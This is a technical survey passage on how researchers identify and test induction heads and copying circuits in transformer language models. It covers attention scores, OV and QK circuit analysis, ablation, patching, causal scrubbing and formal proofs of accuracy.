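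| Position | Current token | Relevant position | Weight there | Weight under even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K | 2 (M) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 6 | M | 3 (P) | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 7 | P | 4 (R) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 8 | R | 5 (K) | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Descriptions of the score disagree about whether it measures attention to the earlier A or to the B after it. *Some common confusion about induction heads* gives the A, and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) gives both versions. The difference matters because duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, would score highly on the A version without finding the token to copy.

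Doan and colleagues used blocks of 50 tokens, each repeated four times, and averaged over five random draws. They excluded the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, they counted the top 3% of heads, 31 out of 1,024, as induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used cutoffs of 1% and 3%. A percentage cutoff selects some heads in any model, even one with no induction heads.

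Two details of the test can distort the score. By the fourth copy of a block, each token has three earlier occurrences, so a head that splits its attention evenly between the three correct targets gives the latest one only 0.33. If every block has 50 tokens, the target is always 49 positions back, and a head that always attended there would get a perfect score without matching any tokens. Varying the block length helps prevent this.

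*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses a ratio instead of a percentage. In sequences of 256 tokens, a pair A B occurs once among random tokens and A returns at the end. Xu divides a head's attention on B by a baseline for the other positions and counts the head as part of the induction circuit if the ratio is at least 50. For previous-token heads, the threshold is 100. The published formula uses evenly spread attention as the baseline, which would limit the ratio to about 255, but Xu reports a ratio of 98 million for one previous-token head. The baseline was therefore probably the head's own average attention to the other positions. In that case, a ratio of 50 corresponds to about 16% of the attention and 100 to about 28%.

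Scores based on exact repeats miss looser matches. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after the rhyming word "dream". The head acts like an induction head, even though "gleam" had not occurred before. They found that heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely.

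### Eigenvalues of the OV circuit

To find out what a head writes, researchers can multiply its OV circuit by the model's token embeddings W_E on one side and by the matrix W_U, which turns the residual stream into logits, on the other:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

Each column of M shows how full attention to one token would change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The diagonal shows how much each token raises its own logit, so a copying head should have a mostly positive diagonal. With 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most the head dimension, often 64. In that case, its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, so they are quick to compute.

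An eigenvector of M is a weighted mixture of tokens that M only scales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture, which is a form of copying. Elhage and colleagues gave each head a copying score from −1 to 1, the sum of M's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. The numerator equals the sum of M's diagonal entries, which is the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits.

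The table gives four examples with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B.

| Effect of attending to a token | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Each raises its own logit by 5 | 5 and 5 | 1 |
| Each raises the other's logit by 5 | 5 and −5 | 0 |
| Each lowers its own logit by 5 | −5 and −5 | −1 |
| A raises A by 1 and B by 2; B raises A by 2 and B by 5 | 5.83 and 0.17 | 1 |

In the last row, the score is perfect even though attending to A raises B's logit more than A's. Positive eigenvalues therefore suggest copying but do not prove it for every token. The calculation also assumes that the attended position holds only its token's embedding, but in later layers it holds much more. It also ignores how later components change the head's output.

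A direct alternative is to run the model on repeated random tokens and measure how much the head's output raises the logit of B relative to the other logits. Doan and colleagues argue that prefix matching is enough to identify induction heads, because copying distinguishes them less clearly from other heads. They cite earlier pruning results in which a model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly as heads were removed, which suggests that nearly all heads copy a little. But a head can have a high prefix-matching score without copying. In Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX model, most of the strongest matching heads made the correct token less likely.

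### The QK circuit and rotary encoding

The QK circuit can be read from the weights in a similar way. For a head in the first layer, the score between a query token with embedding e_a and a key token with embedding e_b is

e_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_b / √d_k

An induction head's keys depend on what a previous-token head wrote, so the calculation has to include that head's OV circuit:

e_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_OV e_b / √d_k

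Entry (a, b) is the part of the attention score that comes from the current token being a and the key position encoding that the token before it was b. If the entries with a = b are much larger than the rest, the two heads are set up to match repeated tokens. Only differences between entries for the same query affect the softmax.

Rotary position encoding complicates this reading because it gives a head a different QK matrix for every distance τ between two positions. It rotates queries and keys, so the score contains W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K, where the rotation R_τ depends on τ.

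The rotation turns each pair of coordinates at a different speed. Suppose a query and key match perfectly in one pair and contribute 1 to the dot product at distance zero. In the fastest pair, which turns by one radian per position, the contribution is 0.54 at a distance of 1 and −0.99 at a distance of 3. In the slowest pair, with d_k = 64 and the common base of 10,000, the contribution is still 0.99 at a distance of 1,000. A head can therefore use fast pairs to find the previous token and slow pairs to find a match far back. A QK matrix computed without the rotation describes how queries and keys match only at distance zero.

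The eigenvalue test usually avoids this problem. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) notes that standard rotary encoding leaves the OV circuit unchanged, so a token sends the same content from any distance. The paper's method also rotates the values, which gives the head a different OV matrix for every distance. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation because its keys and values share a compressed representation.

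### Finding heads from the variety of their outputs

Xu starts with a measurement that needs no target position. For each head, Xu collects the output at the final position over 2,000 texts and calculates the singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which measure how much the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

PR = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ_l σ_l²

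The participation ratio (PR) of a head's outputs is 1 if they all lie along one direction and 4 if they spread equally over four. A head that always attends to the same token produces nearly the same output for every text, while a head that retrieves different content from each text produces varied outputs. Xu adds up PR − 1 over training on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of training tokens counts equally, and ranks the heads by the total.

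A 51-million-parameter model learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. As it learned, the ratio rose from below 3 to above 21 for four of its 128 heads, all in the first layer. In five more models that differed only in their random seed, the method picked other heads, all in the last three of the eight layers. A head's role in one model is therefore weak evidence of the role of the same-numbered head in another, even if the two models have the same architecture and training data.

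The ranking is less useful for finding induction heads in larger models, because many heads retrieve varied content for other reasons. Xu therefore tests every head's attention separately. In Pythia-410M, 11 of 384 heads passed the induction threshold, but only three of them ranked in the top 30. Three heads passed the same threshold in Pythia-1B, three in OLMo-1B and four in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

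Xu also reports that 17 to 19% of heads have identifiable specialized roles in three models of different sizes. These shares are similar largely because Xu classified only the top 21% of heads in each model, which capped the share at 21%, and most of those heads fitted one of the categories. A separate test based on random target positions gave 18% for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but between 5% and 27% for the three larger models.

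### A map of connections between heads

Wang looks for routes in the weights alone, without running the model on any text. If W is the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream and R the matrix through which a later head reads from it, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the reader is equally sensitive to two perpendicular directions and the writer uses only one of them, C² is 1/2. If the directions are unrelated, C² averages one over the width of the stream, or 1/768 in the smallest GPT-2 model. Elhage and colleagues had used this score on selected pairs of heads. Wang computed it for every possible pair, including pairs with neurons in the perceptrons, which took 15 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

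Chance was a poor baseline in GPT-2, because the connection from one head's output to another's keys was significantly stronger than chance for 55% of pairs and significantly weaker for 34%. Wang therefore compared each pair with others of the same kind that were the same number of layers apart, which left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads. For all five known induction heads, the strongest connection into the keys came from the same previous-token head in layer 4.

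A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Silencing that whole community removed 94.7% of the model's gain from repeated text, compared with 60.8% for the five induction heads alone, so the standard attention test had missed heads that contribute to copying. However, Wang could not tell from the weights which community did the copying and had to identify it by testing the heads' behaviour.

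The connections form early in training. In two Pythia models, all kinds of connection were at chance level at the start. Within the first thousand steps, 61 to 84% of the connections into queries and keys were stronger than chance, and none were weaker. Weaker-than-chance connections first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept increasing until the end of training. The map shows which connections the weights allow, but a strong connection may carry no information on a given text.

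### Pieces smaller and larger than a head

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, question whether the head is the right unit to study. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into sums of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction of its input, v_c, and writes along one direction, u_c. The pieces were trained so that only a few matter for any given input, and removing any combination of the others hardly changes the model's output. During training, an adversary searched for the combinations whose removal changed the output most. This search guards against pieces that reproduce the model's output without reflecting how the model computes it.

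A head's score is then a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. Apart from the usual division by √d_k, each pair contributes

(x_i · v_c) (u_cᵀ R_τ u_c′) (v_c′ · x_j)

The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the pieces. The middle factor measures how well the pieces match at distance τ, so it includes rotary encoding.

In the second attention layer, one query piece and one key piece produce most of the attention to recent tokens. Both are active on more than 96% of tokens, and they match most strongly at short distances. That agrees with Fittschen and colleagues' finding that the queries and keys of previous-token heads hardly vary with content. One head in the layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and the usual tests would label it the previous-token head. But the same two pieces also act in most of the layer's other heads.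 When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there, while removing other query pieces made little difference.

The same query piece also matches a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, most strongly at longer distances. Together, the two pieces direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A rarer pair responds to "it" followed by a verb such as "is" or "seems". The heads involved in attending to recent tokens seem to read different parts of the residual stream, though the evidence for this is weak. This would let the layer bring forward more information than one head could.

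### Scores as sums of feature matches

Kamath and colleagues split the residual stream rather than the weights. They use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each residual stream vector from a small number of features. These features are directions that often correspond to recognizable properties of the text. Because the attention score is a product of two vectors, it can then be written as a sum over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, plus terms for biases and for the parts of the vectors that the features don't capture.

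Researchers applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that copied "Sally" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. When the prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended in "Aunt Mary", two matches added to the attention score independently. One paired "Mary" with "token after Mary", as in a textbook induction head, and the other paired the aunt features. A test on random tokens could not have revealed the second match, because random tokens don't form names of relatives.

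The method also explains the rhyming head. The query contains a feature for a vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after a similar sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break as it would in a literal induction head, and only the matching is looser. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns similar sums into human-readable rules, each of which raises or lowers the likelihood of an output feature.

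A list of matches does not fully explain an attention weight, because the softmax also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important negative matches at those positions. Explanations of single examples can also miss the limits of a head's behaviour. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its features suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The same head also joins the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one, so a single label would not describe it.

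### Attention that moves little

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. By Xu's measure, this was the main pattern for 54% of heads in Pythia-1B and 78% in OLMo-1B, although no head in the first two layers of any model behaved this way.

Elhage and colleagues found that when an induction head attends to the first token, it can move almost nothing because that token's value vector is so small. Suppose the first token gets 95% of the attention and has a value vector of length 0.1, while another token gets 5% and has a value vector of length 4. The head moves a vector of length 0.095 from the first token and one of length 0.2 from the other, so the token with less attention has more influence. To check whether a head had several distinct behaviours, Luger and colleagues compared the pairs of tokens between which it moved the longest vectors.

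Sink behavior can also hide a head's second role. One head in Pythia-410M had a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Sorting heads by their strongest pattern would label it a sink, although its induction ratio is well above the threshold. To find every candidate for a role, researchers have to test all heads for that role separately.

### Attention that suppresses

A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token and lowers that token's logit. Its attention pattern can look exactly like a copying head's, but its OV circuit has the opposite sign, as *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* explains. In the two-token table above, the copy-suppression head is the one with a score of −1.

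Suppression can also happen in the QK circuit, where it reduces attention instead of a logit. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from a country to cities outside it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one from abroad, and then named the country. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. After subtracting the averages, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities.

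This pattern was hard to recognize on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to the position of "a", and this head responded to it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A plot of attention between tokens could not have explained this, because the word "a" itself has nothing to do with either country.

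### Repeated tokens

Random tokens are convenient for a test because they make the correct match nearly unique, but this hides a weakness of prefix matching. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to copy strings of letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but with long runs of one letter they sometimes stopped early or continued far past the end.

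Suppose the text is 100 copies of the letter "a" followed by an end marker, with each letter a separate token. After the model has copied one "a", an ideal prefix-matching head finds 100 positions preceded by "a": 99 letters and the end marker. If it attends to them equally, the marker gets 1% of the attention. After 100 copied letters, when the model should stop, 99 of the copied letters also match, so the marker's share falls to 0.5%. The head gives no signal to stop because it matches the same tokens in the original text at every step.

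Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers can't solve this problem however wide they are. The proof covers models that get position information only from a number added to each attention score, where that number stops changing beyond some distance. With limited numerical precision, adding one more identical token to a long enough run doesn't change the prediction at all, so a model that copies the whole run correctly will keep repeating the letter past its end.

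They also built a two-layer transformer that copies by position instead of content. Its first layer rotates the values to record each token's distance from the start of the original or of the copy, as remainders after division by several small primes. With 5, 7, 11 and 13, a distance of 100 becomes the remainders 0, 2, 1 and 9, and no two distances below 5,005 share the same set. The second layer finds the next token in the original by its distance. Trained models with this kind of rotation copied almost perfectly up to a length of about 5,005. Models with standard position encodings failed on long repeated strings, even at lengths within their training range.

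The second layer of that construction would also get a high prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens, because the next token in the original is the correct target under either method. To tell the two methods apart, researchers need strings in which the same token has several possible successors.

### A built-in copying module

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave the model a separate route for copying. Their module compares the final residual stream at the current position with those at all earlier positions and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The weight on each position goes directly to the token there, and repeated tokens add up their weights. The final prediction mixes this distribution with the ordinary one:

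p = (1 − λ) p_ordinary + λ p_copy, with λ = c(1 − s)

Here c is the probability the ordinary output layer gives to a special copy token, and s is the weight the module puts on an option to decline. If c is 0.8 and s is 0.25, copying determines 60% of the final distribution. The model learns all of this from the ordinary next-token loss.

In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the module improved predictions throughout, including for tokens the model did not copy. Models with full attention and the module needed 1.25 times fewer training tokens to reach the final loss of models without it. The gain was greatest for models whose attention layers could attend only to the latest 256 tokens. On a test that hid a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of text, the module raised the accuracy of these models from 14.3% to 99.4%, and that of models with full attention from 49.7% to 54.8%. Godey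 and Artzi attribute much of the improvement to training. The ordinary output layer compresses the error signal for the whole vocabulary into a much smaller vector, and the module gives the signal a second path.

The rest of the model relies on fewer induction heads than usual, probably because the module does some of the copying. Judging these models by their number of induction heads would make them seem to copy less, although they copy better. The module is much easier to read than an ordinary head because it has no OV circuit that could change or suppress what it attends to. Its attention weights, multiplied by λ, are therefore exactly the probabilities that copying adds to each token.

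## How to test that a learned route does the work

A head with a high prefix-matching score on repeated tokens has the attention pattern of an induction head, but the model may not need that head to continue repeated text, and the head may find its target in some other way than the textbook account describes. To test whether the model needs the head, researchers remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. To test an explanation of how the head works, they change the information it should use and the information it should ignore, and check that only the first kind of change affects the output.

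### Removing a head

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text. In the A B C A example, the induction head is the only component that affects the prediction, so we can calculate the result of each ablation.

| Replacement for the head's output | Probability of B | Loss |
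|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.02 |
| Zero | 33% | 1.10 |
| Mean, if all three letters are equally common answers | 33% | 1.10 |
| Output on A C B A | 0.9% | 4.67 |

Resampling does the most damage here because it supplies a specific wrong answer, while zeros and averages supply no specific answer. Losses from different kinds of ablation are therefore not directly comparable. *Causal Scrubbing*, a proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, favours resampling because it keeps the head's outputs in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current text. Zeros and averages can give later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training.

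Small technical choices can change which heads appear important in an ablation. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 on a copying task. The model read four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. An existing program for removing heads zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. Its results had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

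Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. So the model depends on these heads, but they may not be copying heads. Three are in the first layer, where induction heads can't form, and removing the five heads also harmed performance on addition problems. In a larger repeat of the experiment, the extra harm to copying was not clearly greater than for random heads.

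Some heads also score highly for more than one role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. When the researchers removed heads of one type, they kept any that scored in the top 2% for the other. With this control, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning a task from a few examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same ranking in three architectures, though models that gained layers during training or reused the same layers relied on induction heads more than a standard model did.

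### Backup heads

Ablation can underestimate a head's importance if other components compensate for its loss. The best-known example comes from a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When researchers remove the heads that copy "Mary", backup heads take over part of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to measure it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3.

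Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time, because losing a backup matters little while the main heads still work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares each head's importance before and after removing the main heads. This method ranked a known backup head above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing one head at a time.

Backup heads may not switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength λ of a signal instead of deleting it. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is neutral, and at −1 it has the value from a prompt with the opposite answer. They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

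contribution = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.2 and the slope γ is −0.5. The component contributes −0.3 in normal operation, 0.2 when the signal is neutral and 0.7 when it is reversed. It opposes the answer in normal operation and supports it in the other two cases, although it follows the same rule in all three. On true-or-false questions in four language models, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

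Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components for their effect on words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Their result also means that in ordinary ablations λ varies from prompt to prompt without being controlled, so the same backup can look strong in one experiment and weak in another.

### More induction heads without more reliance

Chen, Luo and Pan showed that repetitive training text can strengthen induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether a model trained on such text also relies on these heads more. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public text collection, using about 20 tokens per parameter. One version was trained only on natural text. The others were also trained on snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, in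 reverse order, or in an order chosen by coin flip. At first, a snippet came before half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All versions of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two to three layers closer to the input. Sabry and Belz examined only finished models, so they did not measure when the heads formed during training. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had the strongest induction heads, and they appeared closest to the input. Reversed snippets produced almost no heads that copy backwards.

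The researchers then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, with a minimum of one per layer. Because each layer has only 12 to 24 heads, this meant removing one per layer, for a total of 12 in the smallest model and 30 in each of the others. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy on 19 tasks, such as capitalizing a word, with ten examples in the prompt. Each cell lists the result for induction heads first, then for random heads.

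| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
| With forward copies | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| With reversed copies | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| With both | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

At every size, the natural-text model lost the most when its induction heads were missing. The snippets made almost no difference on standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model did best on the 19 tasks and had a perplexity of 14.1, against 14.9 for the other three.

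Sabry and Belz suggest that training with the snippets produced several heads that can copy, so that when one is missing, others serve as backups. They did not test this by following the heads through training, and their counts support it only partly. In the two smaller model sizes, among the top heads of each layer, more had a positive copying score with snippets than without (5 against 3, and 8 against 7). At 1 billion parameters, 6 had a positive score with forward copies and 12 with natural text.

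The control results also make the ranking less certain. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%, which suggests the measurements are noisy. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on forward copies lost 14.1 points and the natural-text model of the same size lost 10.4. The experiment gives good evidence that a model with stronger induction heads doesn't necessarily rely on them more, but weaker evidence that the snippets reduced reliance.

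### Patching what a head looks at and what it reads

Patching can test individual steps of an explanation. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers run a model on one prompt, save some internal values and insert them into a run on another prompt. The claimed induction route makes a definite prediction for each of these changes to the run on A B C A:

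| Inserted values | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Induction head's attention weights from A C B A | B, because both runs attend to position 2 |
| Induction head's values from A C B A | C, because position 2 now supplies C |
| Induction head's attention weights from B A C A | C, because the head now reads position 3 |
| "Preceded by C" instead of "preceded by A" at position 2 | A, because nothing matches and attention becomes even |

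A different result would refute the corresponding step. For example, if the model still predicted B after the last change, it would not need the previous-token head's "preceded by A" signal to find B. Conversely, copying that signal from a run on A B C A into a run on D B C A should restore the prediction of B. The same intervention should fail in D E C A, which has no B to copy.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions of patching test different things. Inserting values from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, but it misses a head that has a working backup. Inserting normal values into an altered run tests whether a component is sufficient, but it can miss one that works only together with another. Path patching is a narrower test because the inserted value affects only one later component, such as the induction head's keys.

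Whether attention or values matter more depends on the route. Baherwani and colleagues restored much of an ability by patching only the attention patterns from later checkpoints into earlier ones. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports the opposite for a route that helps a model recognize words split into pieces. Patching the outputs of three early heads closed 39% of the gap between the two runs. Almost all of that effect came from the values, and patching the attention patterns had a negligible effect.

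A patch can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the claimed route. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) controls for this by also patching random heads and by taking values from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) ranks heads on one set of examples, chooses how many to patch on a second and measures the effect on a third, so it doesn't select heads using the examples it tests them on.

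### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. It randomly replaces activations wherever the explanation implies that the replacement should not matter. For example, in the sequence A B C A, the key at position 2 may come from any text with an A just before that position, the value from any text with a B at that position, and the query from any text with the same final token. Anything irrelevant under the explanation may come from any text. If the explanation is complete, the average loss should stay the same.

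In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The tests used ordinary web text that ended in tokens for which induction is often useful. Resampling the outputs of the two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored only the information that was important under each explanation and measured how much of the 0.053 increase this reversed.

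| Information that the induction heads receive | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the textbook route uses | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the exact attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

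The textbook route left the loss at about 0.194, so it is not a complete account of these heads. The values are close to the textbook description, but the queries use much more than the current token. The heads may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as in X A B … X A. The induction heads also use the output of some first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token.

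A higher score does not always mean a better explanation, because calling everything important would recover 100% without explaining anything. The last row recovers more partly because it leaves four heads untouched. The researchers preferred a more specific account that recovers 86%. It treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token when forming queries.

### A known circuit on altered prompts

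All of these tests depend on the prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, re-examined the GPT-2 circuit for names, which includes previous-token and induction heads. According to the standard account, the circuit finds the repeated name, "John", and suppresses it, which leaves "Mary". The researchers added sentences that repeated "Mary" as well, so this rule should fail. They measured how much higher the logit was for "Mary" than for "John", first in the full model and then with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated.

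| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit alone did much better than the model it was supposed to explain, partly because of how the ablation was done. The ablation had removed the paths that detect a repeated "Mary" and kept those that detect a repeated "John", so the circuit always suppressed the wrong answer. When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original components, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections. The model reused the same heads but sent them information from more tokens.

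### Proofs of accuracy

Ablation and scrubbing give averages over the examples tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations of how models work to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs. They studied 151 models, each with one layer and one attention head, that had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

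In the QK circuit, the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so each number gets 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one. The OV circuit copies the number that the head attends to. Full attention to a number raises that number's logit about 21.7 above the average of the others. A third term, the direct path from the final token to the output, adds little.

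For an input with one 51 and three 50s, these averages give 51 a weight of 0.53 and the 50s a combined weight of 0.47. The head therefore puts the logit of 51 ahead by about 0.07 × 21.7, or 1.5. Entries in the direct path typically have a size of 2.5. A proof that uses the worst case for both numbers instead of the actual entries must subtract 5 from this lead, so it can't certify this input even if the model answers correctly.

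| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into QK, OV and direct path, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and bound some terms separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that sets everything unexplained to its most harmful value. A proof must therefore allow for small errors compounding. The QK circuit is a product of four matrices. If a simple description of each is off by 10% and the errors all reinforce one another, the product is off by 46%. With ten matrices, it would be off by 159%. Real errors partly cancel, but a proof can't assume this without an explanation of why they do. When the researchers simplified the four matrices separately, the proven bound on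 the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

### Circuits checked by a solver

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver, a program that either proves a statement or returns a counterexample. The task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the solver could check a circuit with learned attention on all 128 possible inputs.

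This was not feasible in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, because multiplying unknown queries by unknown keys makes the formulas too hard. Somani therefore changed the model. Its softmax and perceptron functions had simpler replacements from the start, and further training removed the layer normalization. A short written program then replaced a head's QK circuit, and only the value and output weights of such program heads could still train. The resulting circuit runs from the embeddings through the first perceptron layer and one program head to the output. Somani verified four properties on 1,280 listed prompts:

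- The circuit chooses the same quotation mark as a written rule.
- Changing irrelevant text does not change the choice.
- Removing any of the circuit's three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- Changing each coordinate of the final residual stream by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

The proof covers only the listed prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. The proof also covers only the two quotation marks, not the rest of the vocabulary. Most importantly for learned routes, it does not cover the original head's QK circuit, which the program replaced.

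The third property applies only to the circuit. When Somani removed two program heads from the full model, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts because it already had a backup route. A connection can therefore be provably necessary within a circuit even if removing it barely affects the full model.

### Cost and scope

Removing heads one at a time takes one run per head for each batch of prompts. On a computer without a graphics processor, Huang's main experiment on GPT-2 took 199 seconds and the larger repeat took 429 seconds. Larger models have more heads and each run takes more computation, so researchers often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

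These estimates vary in how closely they match full patching. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with full patching and 95% agreement on the top 20 heads. In Pythia-70M, McCann (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann attributes this to the gradient of the loss being small and noisy at the end of training. Averaging gradients at 32 points between the original and replacement values raised the correlation to 0.98. The simple estimate may have worked in the Llama test because that test measured the probability of a correct answer on altered prompts. McCann's comparison also covered only six layers and eight short texts.

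Testing which heads matter is also easier than testing how they work. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) reports that two heads in the smallest GPT-2 model accounted for 72.8% of the loss difference on an induction task, and eight heads accounted for 98.0%. Path patching was also used on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. The method needs only two inputs at a time, while causal scrubbing generally needs more.

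Proofs have the widest scope but are the hardest to extend. In Gross and colleagues' task, adding a fifth number would multiply the computation needed to check every input by 80. Somani's final check took only 67 seconds, but Somani had first replaced the part of the head that learns where to attend.
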